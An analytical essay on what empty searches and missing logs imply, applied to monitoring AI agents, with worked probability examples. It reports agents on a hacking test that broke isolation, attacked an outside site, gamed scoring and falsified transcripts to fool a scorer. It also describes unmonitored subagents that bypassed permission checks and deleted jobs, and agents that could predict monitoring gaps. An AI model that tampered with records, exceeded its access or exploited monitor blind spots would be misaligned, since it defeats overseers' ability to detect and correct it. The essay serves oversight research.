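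Silence is even weaker evidence when information has to pass through more steps. In the nineteenth century, Walter Cassels argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. Milstead points out that this argument depends on six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If each is 0.6, Eusebius's silence raises the probability that Papias did not know the Gospels from 50 to only about 51 per cent. This is a good model for a company whose agents write summaries of their own sessions, whose monitor reads the summaries and whose staff read the monitor's weekly report. How much staff can learn from a report that mentions no misbehaviour depends on the probability that each earlier step would have passed misbehaviour on, with all those probabilities multiplied together.

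Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts as evidence only where people strongly expected to find something. Researchers in the sciences of the deep past rarely have such expectations, but they still argue from absence. Brewer thinks these arguments are useful because they prompt researchers to investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect the main hypothesis to the evidence. The formula avoids part of the objection because it has no threshold, so finding nothing in a weak search still counts as slight evidence. But Brewer seems right that an empty search is a reason to check one's assumptions, including whether the search worked.

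### The search for Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France airliner with 228 people on board disappeared in a storm over the Atlantic. Investigators knew the wreck had to be within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last reported position. Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon that was designed to emit a sound signal on contact with water. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. A sonar search of the sea floor that August, in an area the ships had not covered, also failed. Another sonar search, in April and May 2010, began in a rectangle that oceanographers had recommended as a 95 per cent confidence zone, and it failed too.

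The French accident investigation bureau then asked search analysts to map where the wreck was likely to be, given everything known, including the failed searches. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains the method. The analysts drew 75,000 possible positions and gave each the same weight. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of every position by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This is the empty-search formula applied to 75,000 places, and it shifted probability from positions that a good search had covered to the others.

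To apply this to the beacon search, the analysts needed its detection probability. They assumed the ships' sensors had a 0.9 chance of picking up a working beacon within range, and went no higher because, in their experience, estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. Data from earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons were so close together that they would survive or fail together, the chance was 0.9 times 0.8, or 0.72, the same calculation as the company's. The analysts gave the second case three quarters of the weight, which made the overall chance 0.77. Each position within range of the ships therefore kept only 23 per cent of its weight before rescaling.

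Stone and colleagues still doubted that the beacons had worked, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had. Searchers returned in 2011, started near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week. It lay in an area of high probability on the second map, and inside the area where the ships had listened. Investigators recovered one beacon, connected it to a fully charged battery and got no signal. Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons probably failed, and that this made the search long and difficult. The silence had greatly lowered the estimated probability that the wreck was in the area where it lay, but it should have barely changed that estimate.

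Ruling out the area because it had already been searched would have done more harm. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the final searchers would not have found the wreck if they had done so. A detection probability of 0.77 was too high, but it allowed for the possibility that the earlier search had missed the wreck, which a probability of 1 would not have done.

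Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says it would have been better to estimate the state of the beacons and the position of the wreck together. Silence would then have lowered the probability that the wreck was within range and raised the probability that the beacons were dead. That increase can be large. If the wreck had been certain to lie within range, and the beacons certain to be either all working or all dead, silence would have raised the probability of dead beacons from 20 to 71 per cent.

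The company gets much less warning of this kind than the searchers at sea did, because they knew there was a wreck and the officer doesn't know whether there was any misuse. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her monitor can't detect credential misuse at all, and that otherwise its recall is 0.9. An empty search raises that 20 per cent only to 21, because the search would probably have been empty even with a working monitor. Allowing for this possible failure makes her probability that the event happened 4.5 per cent after the search, instead of 3.0. She has to test the monitor separately, because one that can't detect misuse produces the same empty reports as a working one watching a well-behaved agent.

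Errors in the detection probability $d$ matter most when $d$ is high. An empty search divides the odds of the event by 100 if $d$ is 0.99, but only by 10 if $d$ is 0.90. Someone who assumes 0.99 when the true value is 0.90 overrates the evidence by a factor of ten, even though their estimate of $d$ is off by only nine percentage points.

### Several searches that all found nothing

If several searches succeed or fail independently, the probability that all of them miss the event is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it:

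$$1-d_{\text{all}}=(1-d_1)(1-d_2)\cdots(1-d_k).$$

If three searches each have an even chance of finding the event, and their chances of missing it are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight. Finding nothing in more independent searches like these would bring us closer to certainty that the event didn't happen.

The miss probabilities of two searches can be multiplied only if the searches fail independently. Suppose the company buys a second monitor, also with recall 0.9, and it finds nothing either. Multiplying 0.28 by 0.28 would lower the officer's estimate to 0.9 per cent, but this is too low because neither monitor can read the lost logs. If the monitors err independently on the logs that do exist, their combined recall is 0.99, the detection probability is 0.792 and the posterior is 2.3 per cent. Adding more monitors could lower the posterior to no less than 2.2 per cent.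 If the second monitor misses exactly the same cases as the first, it adds nothing and the posterior stays at 3.0 per cent. The same reasoning applies to two reviewers who pool their results after reading the same logs.

Stone and colleagues also had to allow for shared failure in a search at sea. Search aircraft looked for floating debris for almost six days before they found any. Stone and colleagues had treated each straight leg of each flight as an independent chance to spot debris, which made six days without a sighting seem unlikely wherever the lost plane had crashed. They therefore assumed a 70 per cent probability that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. As a result, even a position that the search aircraft had flown over many times kept at least 70 per cent of its weight before rescaling.

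An allowance like this seems sensible for AI monitors. If ten monitors with recall 0.9 were independent, together they would miss only one event in ten billion, which isn't believable. If there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten have the same blind spot, their combined recall can't exceed 0.95, however many more monitors the company adds.

Shared blind spots are likely when the monitors are similar language models reading the same text. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a programming test on which some agents copied the correct answers from the project's version history. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, passed one such action as "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the issue. Without that report, asking the same judge ten times would probably have produced much the same mistake each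 time.

Monitors that rely on different signals should do better. Anthropic later tried several defences on the three break-ins from its July 2026 review, all of which happened in test runs. The monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the malicious package, but a separate classifier that looks for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents, including that one. Another classifier, built to stop dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding products, would have blocked two. Three incidents are too few to estimate how independent these systems are.

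### How anyone knows a monitor's recall

Nobody can measure a recall figure like the officer's 0.9 directly on real logs, because that would require knowing about the events the monitor missed. Researchers usually estimate recall with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions. They mix these with ordinary transcripts and count how many of the attacks the monitor flags.

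*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how Anthropic and OpenAI test the monitors they use on agents working inside their own companies. "Offline" means that the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted, so this monitoring is a form of log search. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about its offline monitoring. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot tell from the published figures how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring works overall.

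One reason is that later filters may discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it, and a person who does see it may not recognise the problem. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach human review. Recall over the whole process is the product of the rates at each stage, as in McGrew's three questions. If a monitor flags 90 per cent of attacks, the filters pass on half of those and reviewers recognise 90 per cent of what they see, the recall is about 0.41, and the officer's posterior would be 7.0 per cent.

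*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. If Anthropic picked the 50 at random, a flagged transcript containing real misbehaviour would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The selection, which often involves a first reading by other AI agents, is presumably far better than random. But nearly all the recall of the process then depends on that selection, and GovAI found no published test results for that step.

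According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI said it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. No real session triggered the highest level of alert, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not.

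GovAI points out that this apparent recall of 100 per cent means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. For example, out of 100 incidents, employees might report all 20 blatant ones and none of the 80 subtle ones. A monitor that caught the 20 blatant incidents and 10 of the subtle ones would have a recall of 30 per cent. Both of OpenAI's statements would still be true of it, because it flagged everything that employees reported and some incidents they missed.

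Synthetic attacks avoid this problem because researchers can make them as subtle as they like, but the results apply to real misbehavior only if the attacks resemble what a misbehaving agent would do. GovAI asks companies to make sure that they do. It also recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. An outsider could roughly estimate $d$ from the first three, but would still have to judge how realistic the attacks were.

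Such tests can't measure recall on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, because researchers can't write synthetic examples of them. Zhong and colleagues built a tool, Hodoscope, for this situation. It groups an agent's actions by purpose and highlights those that are unusually common in one model or test compared with others, and a person then looks at the highlighted examples. They used it to discover that agents on another programming benchmark, Commit0, could also recover the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the score of the worst-affected model fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent.

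Zhong and colleagues deliberately don't report Hodoscope's recall, because the tool is meant to produce candidates for people to examine. They measure how soon a reviewer reaches the first confirmed problem, and estimate that the tool reduces the reviewer's work by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random sampling. This makes it useful for finding problems, but doesn't help anyone interpret a search that found nothing. The method also depends on misbehaviour being more common in one group than in another, so something that every model did equally often might not stand out.

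The officer's figure of 0.9 therefore describes the monitor's performance on familiar kinds of misuse. It may be reasonable for her event, because using a credential without permission is fairly familiar and comparing the credentials presented with those issued is a mechanical check. If she were asking whether an agent had done anything seriously wrong at all, she would have no measured recall to use.

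### Anthropic's review of its test runs

Anthropic's retrospective review in 2026 is the best-documented case of a large search that found nothing where there was something to find. The company began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day after seeing signs that some models might have reached the internet. It had identified the three incidents by the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July.

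Until then, no one had complained, but that was very weak evidence that nothing was wrong. To complain, a victim would have had to notice the intrusion, trace it to an AI developer's test and get in touch, and each step was unlikely. Anthropic reports that the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the activity. In one incident, a malicious package was publicly available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The package repository's security systems removed it automatically, but this did not lead anyone to Anthropic. Companies that say no customer has reported a problem are often relying on equally weak evidence.

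The July search missed the fourth break-in, from January 2026, because the AI agents doing the search skipped the set of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic had relied on agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It noticed the omission only in August, while assembling material for METR. The January run involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no more severe than the others.

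The July search had no chance of detecting a break-in in that January run, however well the agents could recognise one, because they never read the transcript. Someone who at the end of July put the chance of one further break-in at 20 per cent, and trusted the search to catch 95 per cent of such cases, would have lowered that estimate to about 1 per cent. If they had allowed for a substantial chance that the search had skipped something, and set $d$ at 0.6, they would have lowered it only to about 9 per cent. The published total of 141,006 runs did not reveal the omission, because it counted only the runs that Anthropic had thought to include.

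Anthropic ran its later, wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The first scan alone cleared the other 98 per cent. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", but this doesn't establish how many less severe incidents there were. Anthropic's assessment doesn't cover a further incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

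The wider search deserves more trust than the one in July because it no longer depended on a correct list of the machines that could reach the internet. It found all four known incidents, which is some evidence of good recall. But Anthropic designed it after studying those incidents, so the result is weaker evidence that the search would find a kind of break-in that nobody at the company had yet seen.

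## When the gap in the logs may be connected with the event

The security officer's figure of 3.0 per cent depends on the assumption that a session containing misuse was no more likely than any other to lose its log. That is reasonable if a disk failure destroyed a fifth of the files. But a session in which an agent tries keys that nobody gave it may also be more likely to crash, so the assumption is not reasonable if most of the missing logs come from sessions that crashed.

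### What the loss depends on

Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme from Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*. Let $Y_{\text{obs}}$ be what the surviving records show, $Y_{\text{mis}}$ what the lost ones would have shown, and $R$ the pattern of which records survived. The scheme sorts cases by whether the probability of $R$ depends on $Y_{\text{obs}}$, $Y_{\text{mis}}$, both, or neither.

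Records are *missing completely at random* if the chance of losing one does not depend on the contents of any record, lost or surviving. The failed disk is an example. When records are missing this way, the surviving logs are a fair sample of all the logs, and the coverage of 0.8 is also the chance that the event's log survived.

*Missing at random* is a confusing name, because it covers records that went missing for a reason, as long as the analyst can still see the reason:

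$$P(R\mid Y_{\text{obs}},Y_{\text{mis}})=P(R\mid Y_{\text{obs}}).$$

Suppose the company's billing records are complete and show that 20,000 sessions were long and 80,000 were short. Long sessions filled up the storage, so the company lost the logs of 12,000 long sessions and 8,000 short ones. Coverage is 0.4 for long sessions and 0.9 for short ones. If the officer thinks a long session is four times as likely as a short one to contain the misuse, the misuse is equally likely to be in either group, and the chance that its log survived is 0.65. The detection probability falls from 0.72 to 0.585, and her posterior rises from 3.0 to 4.4 per cent. This correction is easy because the billing records give the length of every session.

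Monitoring only a sample deliberately creates the same situation. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of Anthropic's monitors for internal use reads 25 per cent of the potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. An analyst who knows these rates can use the one that applies to the kind of action in question.

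Records are *missing not at random* if the chance of losing one depends on what it contained, even after accounting for everything observed. This happens if misuse tends to crash the logging software, or if someone deletes the logs that show misuse. The surviving logs can't rule this out, because checking would require knowing what the missing logs contained.

A gap that a developer chose for other reasons can still become connected with the event, if an agent predicts the gap and misbehaves only there. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its monitoring misses some agent activity in ways that "could in principle be predicted by a sufficiently situationally aware AI". When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses of the monitoring, they did not mention these. As a remedy, thezvi proposes giving every output, however harmless it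 looks, a small random chance of review, so that no agent could be sure of escaping it.

### How much a connected loss changes the estimate

The detection probability is really the chance that the log survives if the event happened, multiplied by recall. Coverage can stand in for that chance only when the event doesn't affect it. Suppose the event lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5. Then the detection probability falls from 0.72 to 0.45, and the officer's posterior is

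$$\frac{0.10\times0.55}{1-0.10\times0.45}\approx0.058,$$

or 5.8 per cent instead of 3.0.

High coverage doesn't protect against this. A company that kept 99.9 per cent of its logs would normally calculate a posterior of 1.1 per cent. But if misuse halves a log's chance of surviving, the right figure is again 5.8 per cent. The company would not notice the problem from its coverage, because one more missing log among 100,000 barely changes the total.

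A missing log can itself be evidence of misuse. Suppose a customer asks about a session in which an agent worked close to some valuable keys. The officer's prior for misuse in that session is 0.001, and she finds that the log is missing. If 20 per cent of ordinary logs go missing, but 60 per cent of logs with misuse in them do, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds of misuse rise from 1 to 999 to 3 to 999, which makes her credence about 0.3 per cent. If logs go missing regardless of content, the ratio is 1 and her credence stays at 0.1 per cent. The ratio would have to be about 1,000 to make misuse as likely as not, although a log missing from a sensitive session tends to feel much more damning than a ratio of 3 justifies.

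The 20,000 missing logs don't raise the officer's estimate for the whole period in the same way, since she would expect about 20,000 to be missing whether or not one of them contained the event. That would change if a single failure destroyed all of them and the event could have caused that failure. Suppose such a failure has a 2 per cent chance of happening in an ordinary year, and a 6 per cent chance if an agent has been using credentials it shouldn't have, because one of those credentials might give it access to the storage system. The failure then multiplies the odds of the event by 3. Searching the 80,000 surviving logs and finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.55, if the event's log had an even chance of surviving. Together, the failure and the empty search raise the officer's estimate from 10 to about 15 per cent.

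### Bounds that assume nothing about the lost logs

All these figures require a guess about how the event affects the survival of its log. Since the late 1980s, the economist Charles Manski has developed a way to avoid such guesses. He works out what the answer would be if the missing data were as favourable as possible, then as unfavourable as possible, and reports the whole range. If $c$ is the coverage, $q_s$ the share of surviving logs that contain misuse and $q_m$ the share of lost logs that do, the overall share is

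$$q=c\,q_s+(1-c)\,q_m.$$

$q_m$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so $q$ lies between $c\,q_s$ and $c\,q_s+(1-c)$. This range always has width $1-c$, the share of logs that are lost.

If we assume for simplicity that the company's monitor is perfect, so that $q_s$ is 0, then between 0 and 20 per cent of sessions involved misuse, or between 0 and 20,000 sessions. The method doesn't help with the officer's question of whether misuse happened at least once, because even one lost log leaves both answers possible. Recovering 10,000 of the lost logs would halve the range for the share of sessions with misuse.

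The officer can get a more useful range by keeping her prior of 10 per cent and the monitor's actual recall of 0.9, and leaving open only the chance that the event's log survived. If the log was certain to survive, her posterior is 1.1 per cent. If it was certain to disappear, she learned nothing from the search and her estimate stays at 10 per cent. Her answer therefore lies between 1.1 and 10 per cent, provided that the loss is not itself evidence, as it was in the storage failure.

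Under Manski's law of decreasing credibility, stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe. In the officer's case, the range shows how much of her 3.0 per cent comes from assuming that the logs went missing at random. Reporting only the range would still be a mistake. If she knows that a disk failed, she has good evidence that survival was close to 0.8, and the ends of the range are not serious possibilities.

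### A classifier that a setting switched off

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had kept its biological weapons classifiers from running on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and give feedback. These classifiers are automated filters that read conversations and block help with such weapons. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. These were real conversations rather than test runs of agents, but they did not take place in a public product.

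A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing the classifiers might have flagged was recorded or reached a reviewer. Anyone who checked the flags for those eleven months would have found none, but their absence would not have been evidence that there was nothing to flag, because the probability of detection was zero.

The cause looks harmless in Rubin's terms, because the setting applied to every conversation on the platforms, whatever it was about, and so the flags were missing for a reason Anthropic could see. But the officer could correct for session length because she still had some logs of long sessions. Here the flags were missing for the entire stream, so Anthropic could extrapolate only from other streams, which had different users. The platforms' users might not have been typical. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic wrote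 that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic still had the conversations, so it later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that a person had sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately ask for harmful content to test a model. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

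This is much better than having lost the conversations. The remaining uncertainty is about recall, most obviously for the red-teaming transcripts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought a red-teaming role would have suited a malicious applicant. Such a person's questions would have looked like those of the other red-teamers. The figures imply that about 378 red-teaming transcripts were flagged. Staff read 30 of them, so a single malicious transcript among those flagged had about an 8 per cent chance of being read.

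Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes that serious help with a weapon takes sustained interaction. But thezvi argues that an attacker might lack only one or a few things, which a single conversation could supply. This also matters for the search, because a reviewer looking for long projects could miss one useful answer.

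After finding the gap, Anthropic now thinks similar problems it doesn't know about are more likely, and it has raised the risk rating it published in February from "very low" to "low". Both changes seem right, because the discovery showed that one of its safeguards could be off for most of a year without anyone noticing. A lack of alerts from the others is therefore weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Another commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends keeping the logs on whenever someone switches off the blocking, and regularly testing filters with synthetic violations.

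An error of this kind can also be connected with the event when nobody meant to hide anything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored, and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. People discovered this when one of the subagents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. The unmonitored agents also had the fewest restrictions, so an analyst who applied the accident rate of monitored agents to them would probably have underestimated their accident rate.

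### Agents that tried to change their transcripts

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest known case of agents trying to alter the records of what they did. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test scored them.

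Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got its flag this way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that at least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about 50 per cent under a looser definition. In every case they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not a human investigator.

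Some of the agents falsified parts of the record. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or over 7 per cent, contain actions that were recorded falsely. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. Most of the transcripts are also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments removed it. By the investigators' own check, the transcripts held slightly over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The investigators found no agent that successfully deleted or rewrote its earlier record.

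Unlike the lost logs discussed so far, a falsified log survives and a monitor can read it, so falsification reduces recall but not coverage. How much it reduces recall depends on which agents do it. If 7 per cent of the company's agents falsified their logs, whether or not they had misused a credential, and this always hid any misuse, the officer's posterior would rise only from 3.0 to 3.5 per cent. If half the agents that misused a credential falsified their logs to hide it, the posterior would be 6.6 per cent, even though falsified logs could be a tiny share of the total.

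### Why the investigators think no agent erased its past

It is harder to know whether any agent managed to erase part of its earlier record, because success would remove some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues doubt that any did, and their reasons amount to the following argument.

1. Erasing a record without leaving a trace is far harder than the small falsifications the agents achieved, so agents that got there would probably have made partly successful attempts on the way.
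2. At least some of those attempts would have shown up in the transcripts or on the message board.
3. The investigators looked for attempts of this intermediate kind and found none.
4. The agents put a lot of effort into one promising approach to erasure, and their messages record a long history of failure.
5. So it is unlikely that any of them succeeded by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

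An empty search can also be evidence about whether an agent erased something. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent credence that it did, and investigators then find no traces of erasure. If a successful erasure had an 80 per cent chance of leaving traces that they would find, the credence falls to about 5 per cent. If that chance was only 50 per cent, it falls to about 11 per cent.

The agents' actions fit the expectation of intermediate attempts. The transcripts show their methods of falsification improving in steps, including experiments that seem to have crashed the agents' own machines. But a sudden gain in access could make such steps unnecessary. Towards the end of the period, agents gained administrator access to the software that hosted the message board. OpenAI reports that the agents compromised more of its infrastructure after 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't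 rule out that agents succeeded in erasing records then.

The investigators concede that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no sign in the transcript, and that they might not have seen a successful attempt that relied on a reset, since a reset wipes recent history. A reset also returned the agent's own memory to an earlier state, but it did not remove messages the agent had already posted, so an agent that had discussed its plan on the board would have left evidence there. The agents also showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, so even if they had altered the record of their actions, an honest account of their reasons could have remained alongside it. These points make it hard to believe that a large joint effort at erasure left no trace, but they are less convincing against one agent that acted alone and told nobody.

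The search is probably the weakest part of the argument. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated sweep for falsified actions missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that founded the message board. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that it misled them. They also say they did not look thoroughly for messages announcing ambitious tampering. The sweep could easily have missed subtler falsifications too, so an 80 per cent chance that the search would find traces seems too high.

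The repeated failures on the board are better evidence. The agents shared a problem and routinely posted methods that worked, so a success would probably have spread as the falsification method did. This inference depends on the board being intact. In the transcripts, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed, and the agents had little reason to make such changes. But OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, and it reports that by 19 July agents had administrator rights on a cluster that ran the board's software, which probably made it feasible to change messages. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days.

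The argument gives good reason to think that agents did not erase their records on a large scale before 13 July, but much less reason to think that no single agent ever erased anything or that nobody altered that week's records the following week. Wijk and colleagues make neither of these last two claims.

### What courts infer from destroyed evidence

Courts have long decided what a missing record implies when someone may have wanted it gone. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to presume they were of the best quality that would fit the setting.

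If someone deliberately destroys a record, that is evidence that the record was unfavourable, because people are much more likely to hide or destroy evidence that would hurt them than evidence that would help them. A careless person loses helpful and harmful records at about the same rate, so the likelihood ratio for a careless loss is close to 1 and the loss is little evidence either way.

In the United States, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) makes this distinction for electronic records in civil cases. It applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may take the most severe measures only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the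 information. These measures are presuming that the information was unfavourable to the party, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, and deciding the whole case against the party.

Before the current rule took effect in 2015, some federal courts allowed the adverse inference when a party lost records through negligence. In 2002, one appeals court reasoned that each party should bear the risk of its own negligence. That argument concerns fairness and incentives more than what the lost records probably contained. The committee that drafted the current rule rejected this approach, noting that negligently lost information might have favoured either side, so presuming it was unfavourable to the party that lost it could distort a trial more than the loss itself would.

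The rule fits badly when an AI agent alters the record. It depends on the intent of a party to the lawsuit, and an agent isn't a party. The ExploitGym agents were also trying to fool a scorer, not to deprive anyone of evidence in court. A judge therefore probably couldn't impose the most severe measures on a company merely because its agents had tampered with their logs, although the tampering might be strong evidence about what the agents had done.

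The officer also doesn't need proof of intent to count a missing log as evidence. If misuse tends to crash the logging software, a missing log is evidence of misuse even though nobody meant to destroy it. Intent matters because it can make the likelihood ratio much larger. Suppose she learns that an employee deleted the log of the session with a prior of 0.001, and only that log, by hand on the day the customer complained. If she judges this 50 times as likely if misuse took place as if it did not, her credence would rise to 4.8 per cent. A jury that presumed the worst from the same evidence would treat the misuse as established.

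## From no findings to a probability: Bayesian and frequentist answers compared

The officer's 3.0 per cent also assumed that agents misused credentials in at most one session. An agent that uses a stray key once may well do it again, so it is more natural to give every session the same small, unknown probability $p$ of misuse, independently of the others. The officer then has to learn about $p$ from a search that found nothing, which frequentists and Bayesians do differently. For simplicity, we again assume that a disk failure destroyed the 20,000 lost logs regardless of their contents.

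### What the search amounts to

A session with a surviving log contains misuse that the monitor finds with probability $0.9p$. The probability that the monitor finds nothing in 80,000 such logs is therefore

$$(1-0.9p)^{80{,}000}\approx e^{-72{,}000p},$$

which is the same as for a perfect search of 72,000 sessions. That leaves the equivalent of 28,000 unchecked sessions, made up of the 20,000 with lost logs and a tenth of the rest. If $p$ were known, the probability that these contain at least one case of misuse would be

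$$1-e^{-28{,}000p}.$$

This is also the probability that the event happened, because any misuse must have gone undetected. If $p$ were one in 100,000, for example, the probability would be 24 per cent, but nobody knows $p$.

### The rule of three

The standard frequentist answer comes from medicine. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand published a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, about what doctors can conclude when a complication has not yet occurred. Their rule of three says that if none of $n$ patients had the complication, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is at most $3/n$. To derive the rule, find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

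$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, rounded. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations across the series, so the smaller series provided hardly any evidence about safety.

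For the company, $n$ is 72,000 and the limit is about 4.2 misuses per 100,000 sessions. If the true rate were higher, a search like this one would have found at least one misuse more than 95 per cent of the time. As with Neyman's intervals, the 95 per cent describes the method, not this particular limit.

At a rate of 4.2 per 100,000, the unchecked sessions would contain 1.17 misuses on average, and the chance of at least one would be

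$$1-e^{-1.17}\approx 0.69.$$

A frequentist can say only that, with 95 per cent confidence, the chance that the agent misbehaved was no higher than 69 per cent. The chance would be 69 per cent if the rate were exactly at its upper limit, but the data are also compatible with a rate of zero, which would make the chance zero. It would therefore be wrong to report 69 per cent as the probability that the agent misbehaved.

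Such limits can look alarming when the sample is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that regulators tell companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and that the rule can overstate how often those side effects occur.

### A limit on the number of undetected misuses

The officer is asking about sessions that have already happened, so she may prefer a limit on the number of undetected misuses to a limit on the rate. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals (2020)* describes Thatcher's 1964 method, which does not require knowing the rate. If misuse occurred in $y$ sessions, each had a 0.28 chance of escaping the search, so the probability that all of them escaped is $0.28^y$. This is 28 per cent for one session, 7.8 per cent for two and 2.2 per cent for three. The method rules out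 every number for which the probability is 5 per cent or less, which leaves a 95 per cent prediction limit of two.

"At most two undetected misuses" describes the events themselves, and the method behind it gives a high enough limit at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the rate is. But it doesn't give the probabilities of zero, one and two misuses, so it doesn't answer the officer's question, which is whether there were any. The limit would fall to zero only if the detection probability were at least 0.95, which no monitor could achieve while a fifth of the logs are missing.

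The prediction limit depends on the share of sessions searched, whereas the rule of three depends on the number searched. A company that had effectively checked 72 of its 100 sessions would also get a prediction limit of two, but its rule-of-three limit on the rate would be about 4 per cent. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If no resident who reports has been burgled, we can be more confident that the city had no burglaries when 99 per cent of residents have reported than when only 10 per cent have.

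### Three priors and three answers

A Bayesian can answer the officer's question directly, but needs a prior for $p$. Let $M(n)$ be the probability, before the search, that $n$ sessions in a row contain no misuse. For a prior with density $f$,

$$M(n)=\int (1-p)^n f(p)\,dp.$$

The probability that all 100,000 sessions are clean, given that 72,000 are, is $M(100{,}000)/M(72{,}000)$. The probability that the event happened is therefore

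$$P(E\mid\text{nothing found})=1-\frac{M(100{,}000)}{M(72{,}000)}.$$

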